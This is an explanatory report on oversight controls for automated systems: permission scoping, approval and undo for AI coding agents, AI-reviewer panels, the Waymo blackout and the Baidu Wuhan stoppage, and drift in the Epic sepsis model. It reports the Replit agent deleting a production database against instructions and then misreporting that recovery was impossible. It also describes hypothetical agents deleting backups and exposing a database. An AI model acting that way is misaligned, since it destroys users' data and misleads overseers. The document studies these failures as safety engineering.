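AWS told several outlets that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure which actions it can take. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* concludes that the AI did not bypass the engineers, but the default setting is not enough to establish that. It does not show whether the engineer approved the deletion or had told Kiro to stop asking, and in either case the authorisation prompt did not prevent the outage. The senior employee's remark that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" suggests that the engineer had told Kiro to stop asking.

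A confirmation prompt is part of the agent's own program, and the user can usually switch it off. The person who responds to it is the one who most wants the task finished, and it shows them the command but not its consequences. Users may also start approving by habit, as He and Yu expect of operators who review dozens of harmless requests an hour.

The cloud service itself enforces the limits of an agent's role. If the role does not include permission to delete, the service rejects a delete command even when the user has clicked "yes".

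A second person's approval is an enforced limit if the cloud will not carry out the command without it. But if the agent's program merely waits for a colleague to click, an agent with the right credentials can send the command by another route. According to the Financial Times, AWS normally required a second approval, but the engineers in both incidents did not need one.

### Seven controls for one small task

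Suppose a billing dashboard shows the wrong total for customers who pay in yen, and an engineer asks an agent to fix the bug, which should take about an hour. The table shows what seven common controls would do if the agent decided to delete the dashboard's production environment. The delays are rough illustrations. Those for human approval come from He and Yu, who assumed, but did not measure, that half of requests get an answer within 12 minutes and one in a hundred takes longer than two hours.

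| Control | What it means for this task | Does it stop the deletion? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | The agent signs in under its own name | No, but the log shows who acted, and the other controls can apply to the agent alone | A few minutes, once |
| Permissions scoped to the task | The agent can read the dashboard's logs and propose changes to its code | Yes | None, or 10 to 20 minutes if it needs a permission that nobody foresaw |
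| Expiry | Access ends after two hours | Only after the two hours | A minute to renew |
| Approval for destructive actions | The cloud deletes nothing without a second engineer's signature | Yes, if that engineer refuses | None for ordinary edits; typically 12 minutes for a deletion |
| Staged rollout | Changes go to a test copy, then to 1% of customers, then to everyone | Yes, if the agent can reach only the test copy | An hour to a day |
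| Backups out of reach | Copies are in an account that the agent cannot enter | No, but the data survive | None during the task |
| Undo | The operator can restore the last working version | No, but the outage is shorter | A few minutes to save a version beforehand |

Scoped permissions offer the best balance of protection and effort here. They stop the deletion without requiring anyone's attention at the time, and they add almost no work when the engineer has judged the task correctly. But someone has to know in advance what the task involves. If the wrong total comes from a damaged database, permission to edit the dashboard's code is not enough, and a hurried engineer may give the agent full permissions. Adding only the missing permission for an hour is better.

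Approval works best when only a short list of actions requires it. If an agent issues forty commands in an hour's work and a colleague takes 12 minutes to approve each one, the approvals add eight hours of waiting. If only deletions need approval, most tasks involve no waiting. Approval also requires people to do the reviewing, and Quinn points out that Amazon made peer review mandatory after laying off thousands of people.

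Backups matter most when the other controls have failed, so they should not depend on the same credentials. He and Yu describe a hypothetical agent assigned to keep database storage below 80% full. It finds the backup storage 95% full and assumes from the name of a folder called "active" that it holds backups still in progress. The folder actually contains the only copies from which the company could restore its database, and the agent deletes them without exceeding its permissions. If the backups were in a different account, the agent could delete only the working data.

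### Granting an agent less than one's own authority

The controls in the table require a way for engineers to delegate part of their authority. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) does this with signed tokens. Each token lists the person delegating, the agent, the agent's permissions and the expiry time. An agent can never receive a permission that the engineer lacks, and if it passes work to a second agent, that agent cannot receive permissions the first one lacked.

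Similarly, adding a policy can only reduce what an agent may do. An action needs permission from every applicable policy, a single prohibition blocks it, and the strictest numerical limit applies. Suppose the company allows engineers to read, edit and deploy the dashboard, with at most 100 changes a day. The billing team allows only reading and editing, with at most 20 changes a day, and forbids deletion. An agent under both policies may read and edit the dashboard, with at most 20 changes a day, but may not deploy or delete it.

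A policy can also require signed proof that an earlier step is complete. For example, an operator could allow an agent to delete an environment only after the backup service has certified a fresh copy. The agent's own statement that it has made a backup would not be enough. The rules still apply in an emergency, but administrators create a temporary group with extra permissions that expire automatically.

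Rajagopalan and Rao prove that every operation under their system complies with the combined policy and leaves a tamper-evident record. The proof assumes that nobody can break the cryptography, that the central services storing policies and keys are trustworthy, and that the code checking each request works correctly and cannot be bypassed. The last assumption may not hold on an ordinary engineer's laptop. If the engineer's full credentials are still on it, the agent can send a command directly to the cloud, and no policy will apply unless the cloud runs the same checks.

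They also ran 174 tests, in which the system blocked every attack and no legitimate requests. The tests repeat only 18 attack variants in different software frameworks. Rajagopalan works for a security company, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. The attacks include stolen credentials and instructions hidden in documents, but nobody has suggested that an attacker was involved in the AWS outage.

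The system would have enforced Amazon's misconfigured role as reliably as a correct one, and would have stopped the deletion only if somebody had written a policy against it. Rajagopalan and Rao leave the content of policies to the user, and a missing policy adds no restriction. If the company allows an engineer to delete environments, and neither the engineer nor the billing team forbids the agent to do so, the system will confirm that the request is authentic and permit it.

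### Permitted actions that do harm

Even a well-designed role has to include some dangerous actions if the agent is to be useful. In an example from He and Yu, an agent investigating why an application cannot reach its database suspects the firewall and opens the database to the entire internet. Managing firewall rules is part of the agent's job, and the command is correctly written. Fixed rules can block this particular mistake, but nobody can list every action that is harmless in one situation and disastrous in another.

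In He and Yu's system, Semantic Quorum Assurance, the agent therefore has no permission to change anything. It submits a proposal with the evidence it has collected, naming the resource, the action and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. A panel of AI reviewers, each with a different role such as database administrator or security auditor, can read this material but cannot act on it. Each reviewer votes, with better records giving some votes more weight, and some roles have a veto. A separate program, the gate, checks the signatures on the votes and makes the change only if the approvals reach a threshold.

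The size of the panel and the threshold depend on a risk score between 0 and 1. The score starts from a base risk, which is the largest of three values: the irreversibility of the action, the sensitivity of the data, and the share of the system affected multiplied by the level of privilege required. Irreversibility and sensitivity can be weighted. Because the formula uses the largest value instead of an average, an irreversible deletion scores high even if it affects only one small service.

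Missing or outdated evidence raises the score further. If *B* is the base risk, *U* the uncertainty of the evidence and *η* a weight that the operator chooses, then

> risk = 1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *ηU*)

With *η* = 0.5, a change to a text label with a base risk of 0.1 keeps that score when the evidence is complete. If most of the measurements are missing and *U* is 0.8, its score rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46. A deletion with a base risk of 0.9 rises only to 0.94. Missing measurements therefore lead to closer review of changes that would otherwise get little attention.

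He and Yu prove that no change can happen without a valid set of votes if every change must pass through the gate, the gate works correctly and its keys are secure. They acknowledge that this does not prove that an approved change is safe. To assess safety, they rely on a test with 500 invented scenarios, 400 of which they set aside for the final evaluation. After they excluded ambiguous cases, 250 harmless and 120 dangerous changes remained, and the reviewers judged each five times.

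| Who checks the proposal | Dangerous changes approved | Harmless changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent that made the proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A mixed panel with vetoes | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The 0.3% is about two wrong approvals in 600 trials. Decisions on the riskiest changes, which went to seven reviewers, typically took about four seconds.

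The panel of copies did no better than the agent checking its own work, perhaps partly because the copies were all of a small, fast model, while the mixed panel also included stronger models. Giving the reviewers different roles also helped. Wrong approvals rose to 14.8% when they had generic instructions instead of specialist ones.

The result is promising but may not hold in a real cloud. He and Yu generated the scenarios from templates, so a reviewer told to look for lost backups faced the kinds of danger its designers had anticipated. They did not test human reviewers, so the experiment cannot show whether the panel is safer than a competent colleague. Like Rajagopalan and Rao's checks, the gate is useless if the agent still has an engineer's credentials and can use them to bypass it.

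### Three reviewers with the same blind spot

Adding reviewers can make a dangerous approval much less likely if their mistakes are independent. If three such reviewers each miss 10% of faults, all three miss the same fault in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of cases, or one in 1,000.

Now suppose that all three reviewers share a blind spot containing 5% of faults, perhaps because they learned from similar texts or read the same outdated measurements. Each reviewer can still have an overall miss rate of 10% if it misses every fault in the blind spot and about 5.3% of the others, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is roughly 0.10. Together, the three miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5.01%, which is roughly 50 faults in 1,000. Ten reviewers with the same blind spot would still miss about 5%. Somebody who tests the reviewers one at a time sees a 10% miss rate with or without the shared blind spot, and so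 cannot tell whether it exists.

He and Yu simulated this effect by making the reviewers' mistakes coincide more and more often. When they coincided as closely as possible, the mixed panel approved 8.4% of dangerous changes, compared with 0.1% when the mistakes were unrelated.

The calculation also assumes that a single objection blocks a proposal. If two approvals out of three are enough, independent reviewers let 2.8% of faults through instead of 0.1%. But requiring all three approvals blocks more harmless changes. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 3% of them, the three together reject almost 9%.

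Adding a different kind of check catches more faults than adding another similar model. An ordinary program could block the deletion of any environment that has received customer traffic in the past hour. If this rule caught three fifths of the faults in the shared blind spot, the share of faults that got through would fall from 5% to about 2%. The program needs only a reliable count of requests from a source that neither the agent nor the reviewers control, and it doesn't have to assess the reason for the deletion.

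### Undoing an agent's changes

Some faults will pass every check, so it matters how quickly an operator can reverse them. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) made undo the central safety feature of STRATUS, a team of AI agents that finds and repairs faults in cloud services. Their rule, transactional no-regression, is that an attempted repair must not leave the service worse off than before. If the service's health declines after a repair, the system reverses the commands and tries something else. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS had at least 1.5 times the success rate of earlier repair agents. Undo improved performance as well as safety because it let the agents try again after a failed repair.

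The rule holds only if each command has a true inverse and nobody else changes the system in the meantime. Restoring an earlier setting usually meets these conditions, but restoring a deleted database from last night's copy loses every entry made since. A sent payment or email cannot be recalled, and a database that was open to the internet for ten minutes may already have been copied.

People also have to know when an agent's actions can be undone. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function, and it worked. His instruction was only a request to the model, like the waterworks' request for moderate doses. Replit's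 chief executive later announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones, which would enforce the limit Lemkin had requested.

Operators can decide which of an agent's actions most need a reviewer's time by how easily each can be reversed. An agent that corrects the yen total can publish its change to a small group of customers immediately, as long as a program monitors the results and can restore the old version within a minute. Deleting the environment should wait for a second person's approval, even at 03:00, because the delay is at most a couple of hours and rebuilding may take longer. Waiting is hard during an outage, when deleting the environment and starting again can look like the fastest repair. Operators can prepare by timing a full rebuild on a test copy, so that the person approving the deletion knows whether the service will be back in ten minutes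 or in 13 hours.

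## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025: robotaxis waiting for remote help

Waiting for a person's approval does little harm when the pending action is a deletion, because nothing changes in the meantime, but a robotaxi has to wait in the street. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Driverless cars run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on and waited for remote staff, who could not keep up with the cars' requests.

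Waymo's cars drive themselves, but in uncertain situations a car can send a question to a staff member elsewhere, a process called remote assistance. Unlike the 737 MAX's pilots, this person is not in the vehicle and may have many other vehicles to deal with.

Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxis to carry passengers, give the fullest account of the day. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions on 30 January. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) followed two weeks later and gives the city's account, which the agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency management departments. Waymo opposes most new rules and the city wants more of them, so neither side is neutral.

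### The afternoon by the clock

The table combines the two filings with text messages and a press statement from Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Waymo | City |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First dark signals; the cars cross them without notable trouble | |
| 2:20 pm | | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
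| About 3:00 pm | Starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Emergency dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline for first responders |
| 4:00 pm | Tells a newspaper that it is still serving the city | |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal | |
| 5:14 pm | | An ambulance sets out, meets a stopped Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 pm | | Dispatchers report a Waymo car blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue; ten minutes later, one of them is still on hold |
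| 5:46 pm | | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine |
| 5:55 pm | Suspends its ride service | |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | Cars park or return to depots | Reports of stopped cars peak |
| 8:24 pm | The chief executive texts the mayor that all the locations he named are clear | |

Waymo dates the trouble to about 5:00 pm, but the city has records of a car blocking the way at 2:20 pm and of hotline calls from about 3:00 pm. Both accounts can be right, because a few robotaxis obstruct traffic even on a normal Saturday. The early cases did not prove that the fleet was in difficulty, but they were a reason to look more closely.

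Reports peaked after Waymo suspended its service. The suspension stopped new rides, but the cars already on the road still had to find a parking space or cross more dark junctions on the way to a depot. A fallback that takes hours has to start well before conditions become unmanageable.

### Why the cars asked and waited

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and then goes in turn. In some cases, a car also asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to proceed, and waits in place until they answer. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, that it introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages.

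A car must establish that a signal is dark before it applies the four-way rule. A lorry or low sun may hide a working light, or one lamp may have failed while the cross traffic still has green. A police officer may also be directing traffic by hand, as happened at some junctions that day, and the four-way rule then no longer applies. Waymo does not say which of these doubts led its cars to request help, but any of them would justify waiting thirty seconds to avoid driving into crossing traffic.

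Like System B in the first example, the cars refer uncertain cases to a person, which works as long as people can keep up. On a normal day, one car's need for help has little to do with another's, but in a blackout hundreds of cars need help for the same reason within the same hour.

### What the figures count

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. The company says its fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but it does not say how many of these crossings required a person's confirmation.

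The cars also made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition of a "stoppage event", which is a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. The 829 cars in the area made about two such stops each on average, although SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026.

In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, in at least 63 cases by SFCTA's count, although some of these were parked out of the way. The percentage counts a two-minute stop the same as a 40-minute one. Even if every stop had lasted only two minutes, the cars would have stood still for a total of 53 hours. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

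Waymo points out that not all 1,593 stops happened at dark signals. A car may have stopped because of congestion, another driver's erratic behaviour or a stationary vehicle ahead. Waymo adds that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed help. This is a fair caveat when judging how well the cars handle dark signals, and it means that dividing 1,593 by 7,000 does not give a failure rate. But a stopped car can block an ambulance whatever the reason for the stop, and a Waymo car that stops because another one is blocking the lane is part of the same problem.

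The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It counted multiple reports of the same incident as one and left out complaints that gave no location. About a quarter of the incidents involved more than one robotaxi. In seven incidents, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

According to SFMTA, these records significantly undercount the problem because staff put their normal duties before paperwork in an emergency. Transport controllers heard of more blockages than anyone wrote down. First responders recorded at least four incidents in which they moved cars, while Waymo knew of two. The rise from six to 42 could be partly because people were more willing to report a stopped car during a blackout, but the ambulance and fire crews were delayed regardless of how many people called.

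Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totalling two hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, including most of one 53-minute call, while the city was receiving about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. An earlier warning came on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, totalling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. This was another common-mode failure, because the hotline meant to help with stuck cars was overloaded for the same reason the cars were stuck.

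### How the queue grows

Waymo would not tell the hearing its ratio of remote staff to vehicles, so the figures below are invented. Twenty people answer requests, and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can clear 40 a minute. On a normal day, 30 requests come in each minute and hardly any cars wait. When the traffic lights fail, requests rise to 60 a minute and the queue grows by 20 every minute.

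| Time since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 80 | 2 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 600 | 15 minutes |

After four minutes, a car with a new question will wait at least two minutes, long enough to count as a stoppage event, even though the staff are working as fast as before and no software has failed. If requests return to normal after half an hour, the queue shrinks by only ten requests a minute and takes another hour to clear.

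The table overstates the problem in one respect. Stopped cars send no further requests, so the queue grows more slowly as more cars stop. If 800 moving cars send 60 requests a minute, each car sends one about every 13 minutes. Once 267 cars have stopped, the other 533 send only 40 requests a minute, which the staff can just manage. The queue then stops growing, with a third of the fleet stationary and a wait of almost seven minutes per request.

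In a larger blackout, cars would meet dark signals more often. If moving cars asked for help twice as often, the queue would settle with 533 cars stationary and a wait of about 13 minutes. In both cases, the staff answer 40 requests a minute and the waiting time is steady, so a manager can't tell the two apart from the number of answers alone and needs to see how many cars are stationary and for how long.

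### More staff, fewer questions or fewer cars

With 60 requests a minute, the operator needs 30 people to keep up and 40 to have the same slack as on a normal day. With 120 requests a minute, it needs 60 people to keep up and 80 to have that slack. Most of these people would have nothing to do in an ordinary week. The operator could call in extra staff when a surge begins, but in the example it has four minutes before waits reach two minutes.

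Reducing the need for requests works faster. Suppose that 30 of the 60 requests a minute are the usual ones and the other 30 concern dark signals. If the operator can send its cars a blackout notice, and this eliminates nine tenths of the requests about dark signals, 33 requests a minute remain, which the original twenty people can handle. If requests would otherwise reach 120 a minute, with the usual 30 unchanged, 39 remain, just below the limit.

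However, the questions were meant to prevent mistakes. If staff had been preventing one wrong crossing in every 1,000, then 7,000 crossings without their confirmation would include seven wrong ones. Whether to drop the check depends on how often staff answer "no". If they almost never do, the check adds delay and little safety, but Waymo's accounts of the blackout do not include this figure.

The operator can also take cars off the road early. In the example with 60 requests a minute, only 533 of the 800 cars are moving at any time once the queue has settled. If the operator had sent the other 267 to a depot at the start, just as many cars would be carrying passengers, and those 267 would not be standing at junctions. In practice it should withdraw more than 267, because requests arrive unevenly and staff with no slack soon fall behind.

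The order in which staff answer requests also matters. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can lengthen delays beyond what the shortage of staff alone would cause. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars stand in a row and staff answer the last one first, that car still cannot move. Smith was speculating about the cause, but Waymo later told the hearing that it had introduced a form of triage.

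### When hundreds of cars stop together

Stopping when in doubt is sensible for a single car on a city street, because other drivers can steer around it and it usually gets an answer quickly. It is less clear whether the stopped car has reached a minimal risk condition. Smith has argued for years that SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He would classify a car as level 4, meaning it does not depend on a person to take over, if it keeps moving safely or reaches such a condition while it waits for help. He thinks level 3 is arguably the better description for a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

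A blackout can leave many robotaxis waiting for help at once because they run the same software, meet the same dark signals and rely on the same staff. If each of 800 cars spent 1% of its time waiting, independently of the others, about eight would be stopped at any moment, scattered across the city, and 30 at once would practically never happen. One resident told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding the junction outside his home during the blackout, and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them.

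The harm can grow faster than the number of stopped cars. An ambulance can avoid one blocked street by taking the next, unless that is blocked too. A stopped car also holds up the traffic behind it, which may include other robotaxis that then count as stopped too.

Moving the cars takes up firefighters' time when they are needed elsewhere. According to SFMTA, firefighters first try to direct a robotaxi with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's outside speaker. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release control so a firefighter can drive it away. A crew can do this for one car, but it becomes a serious burden if several are in the way during a fire.

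To find this problem, the operator has to test what happens when a large part of the fleet requests help at the same time. Testing one car at one junction with its traffic lights out would not reveal it, because the car would stop, get a quick answer and appear to have handled the situation well.

It is unclear how much of the congestion the robotaxis caused. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights, and the city acknowledges that it cannot easily separate the cars' effects from the blackout's. Most of the additional emergency calls were unrelated to robotaxis.

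### Waymo's changes and Koopman's criticism

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals, and it could mark a region as blacked out. Cars in a marked region receive notice of the blackout and ask less often. A Waymo manager told the March hearing that the cars then do not need to contact remote assistance about dark lights at all (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training.

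The alert improves observability, while marking a region gives the cars more authority by letting them cross there without a person's approval for a limited time. Both changes address the cause of the queue in the example, but they depend on somebody knowing where the power is out and on the cars receiving the message. An earthquake could put out the traffic lights, damage the roads and disrupt mobile networks at the same time. Cars operating as if there were only a power cut might then proceed too readily, and cars that never received the message would still request approval and wait.

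Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once. He said it did not appear to be a software failure in the cars, and that the company should have suspended service as soon as they began to have problems.

The timeline partly supports him. Waymo had detected dark signals at noon and lost power at its own facilities by about 3 pm, and it kept operating for nearly an hour after requests surged. In Waymo's defence, the cars coped for most of the afternoon, and stopping at noon would have left passengers with fewer ways to travel when some trains were not running either. An operator can avoid weighing these considerations under pressure by deciding beforehand when to stop accepting rides, for example whenever the average wait for remote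 assistance exceeds one minute.

Koopman also wants regulators to require proof that companies can handle an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In the same report, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for federal rules on remote operations and for backup operations in case of a catastrophic failure. Adding staff in the same building would not provide that backup if the building lost its connection.

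The city wants robotaxi companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, discuss them with local agencies, test them in joint exercises and revise them when the fleet or service area grows. As the queue example shows, a company that doubles its fleet without doubling its remote staff may be unable to handle a blackout it could have managed a year earlier.

The city also wants to know the number, duration and location of stoppages. At a regulatory conference on 9 January, Waymo's representative refused to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports. Waymo voluntarily published the total three weeks later. But without the durations and locations, the city cannot check whether stopped cars blocked a fire station or a bus route, and it cannot use the data to plan exercises. Waymo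 argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in its proceeding.

### What regulators have decided since

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which permits companies to operate driverless cars, updated its rules on 28 April 2026 (California Assembly Transportation Committee, 2026). Companies must now respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local emergency officials can also order a fleet out of an area electronically, and Sierra Daily News reports that the company must pass the order to its cars within two minutes. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*).

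The California DMV bases the duty to leave an area on a 2024 state law, so these rules are not simply a reaction to the blackout. Still, the time limit for calls addresses one of the city's main complaints. If Waymo had answered each of the 31 calls within 30 seconds, dispatchers would have waited at most about 15 minutes in total.

The order to leave an area may achieve less, because the deadline is for the company to instruct the car, not for the car to leave, and a car that is boxed in cannot leave. On the evening of the blackout, the city sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 pm to avoid the area around the Grant Avenue fire. At 5:43 pm, a Waymo car was fully blocking the street.

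SB 1246, a bill in the state legislature, would come closer to regulating the result. An earlier version analysed by the California Legislature required companies to remove an obstructing car within five minutes of detecting the obstruction if the car could drive, or within 30 minutes if it needed staff or a tow truck. Such a deadline applies whether the cause is a dark signal, a lost connection or a shortage of staff. Conklin (2026), who lobbies for California's cities and supports the bill, reports in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that it was waiting for a vote in the Assembly on 19 August.

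The new DMV rules also let the department restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in certain weather, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* explains. A limit on fleet size could keep the number of cars in proportion to the staff who support them. In November 2026, the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways because of an "imminent hazard" after incidents in construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The order is an example of a regulator narrowing an operating domain without ending the whole service, though it was unrelated to dark signals.

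By contrast, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo on 14 August to expand to the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and much of Southern California. Maxwell's *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company plans to grow gradually. Three weeks later, the commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) proposed rules on airports, exemptions, suspended permits and the disclosure of operating domains. It does not cover the emergency plans that San Francisco had asked the commission to consider early. The proposal had no legal force until the commission voted, which could happen on 8 October at the earliest.

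### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 pm. They later attributed the disruption to a suspected system failure and said that nobody was injured (Caixin Global, 2026). In a video that Reuters cited, a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected (The Express Tribune, 2026). Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city at the time.

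Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Passengers could open the doors, but Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, notes that some stayed inside because of the heavy traffic and called the police.

The cause is less certain than the stoppage. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Phoenix, says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. It also mentions rear-end collisions and emergency buttons that brought no effective help. It names no source for these details, and Baidu had not commented on the cause when The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* appeared in April.

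According to that report, which is based on unnamed sources, the authorities suspended new licences for driverless cars nationwide and stopped Baidu's service in Wuhan. San Vicente (2026) writes in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* that China began issuing licences again in July. Two weeks earlier, most of the Wuhan cars were still under covers in car parks, according to 凤凰网科技.

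If the commentary is right about the cause, the two stoppages had similar results for different reasons. In San Francisco, the cars could request help, but too few people were available to answer. In Wuhan, the cars had lost their connection, so adding remote staff or sending the cars a message marking a region would not have helped.

A car that loses its connection needs a fallback it can carry out alone. 凤凰网科技 reports that a draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, requires the driving system to handle the situation locally when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and forbids leaving it to remote staff. On an elevated road without a hard shoulder, the safest option may be to drive slowly to the next exit and park there. However, a manoeuvre to clear the road can injure someone, as in the Cruise crash of October 2023.

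Disconnecting fifty cars in a test instead of one would show what the other cars do when the first few have taken all the parking spaces, as well as whether a car can find a space.

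## Sepsis prediction in hospitals: noticing when a model no longer fits its patients

When a hospital's patients change, a model that predicts illness keeps producing scores that look the same as before, so the problem is harder to notice than a robotaxi stopped in the road. Hospitals had this problem with the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection that damages the body's organs. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis as it develops.

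Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of more than half of US hospitals, released its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and converts the sum into a risk. Epic built it from more than 400,000 hospital visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Nearly every hospital that later used the model therefore had different patients from those in the data.

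### The 2021 test at Michigan Medicine

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with what happened to 27,697 patients during 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. A score of 6 or more counted as an alert.

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
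| Prevalence | Share of stays with sepsis | 7% (2,552 of 38,455) |
| AUC (area under the curve) | Chance that a random stay with sepsis has a higher score than a random stay without it; guessing gives 50% | 63% |
| Sensitivity | Share of sepsis cases with an alert | 33% (843 of 2,552) |
| Alert rate | Share of all stays with an alert | 18% (6,971 of 38,455) |

Epic had reported an AUC of 76% to 83%. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the gap to definitions. Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model's first version also used antibiotics as an input. In such a test, a high score counts as a success even if doctors are already treating the patient and learn nothing new from it. The Michigan team excluded scores from after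 the intervention. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of little clinical value.

Definitions explain only part of the difference between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a later study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs for the model's first version ranging from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%.

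### Why seven out of eight alerts were wrong

Of 1,000 stays at Michigan, about 70 involved sepsis and 180 triggered an alert. With a sensitivity of 33%, the model flagged 23 of the 70 cases, so 23 of the 180 alerts were right:

> share of alerts that are right = prevalence × sensitivity ÷ alert rate = 0.07 × 0.33 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 13%

Of the 6,971 patients the model flagged, 843 (12%) had sepsis. A nurse who checked all of them would see about eight patients for each case found.

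The alerts still carried some information, because the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis and only 17% of the others. But the share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common sepsis is, so it can change a great deal when the patients change, even if the model distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it as well as before. If the two rates stay the same, only about 4% of alerts are correct when prevalence falls to 2%, compared with about a third when it rises to 20%.

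Many of the correct alerts were for patients doctors were already treating. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. In a statement quoted by TechTarget, Epic replied that clinicians might have missed these patients, and that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. Epic also recommended a higher threshold for doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic has a point about the 183 patients. But a higher threshold reduces false alarms by making the model alert less often, so it would miss even more than the 67% of cases it already missed, and the AUC would stay the same.

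The model's alerts also often gave no advance warning. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments, so about half of the alerts came no earlier than the sepsis itself.

### Alerts in the first wave of COVID-19

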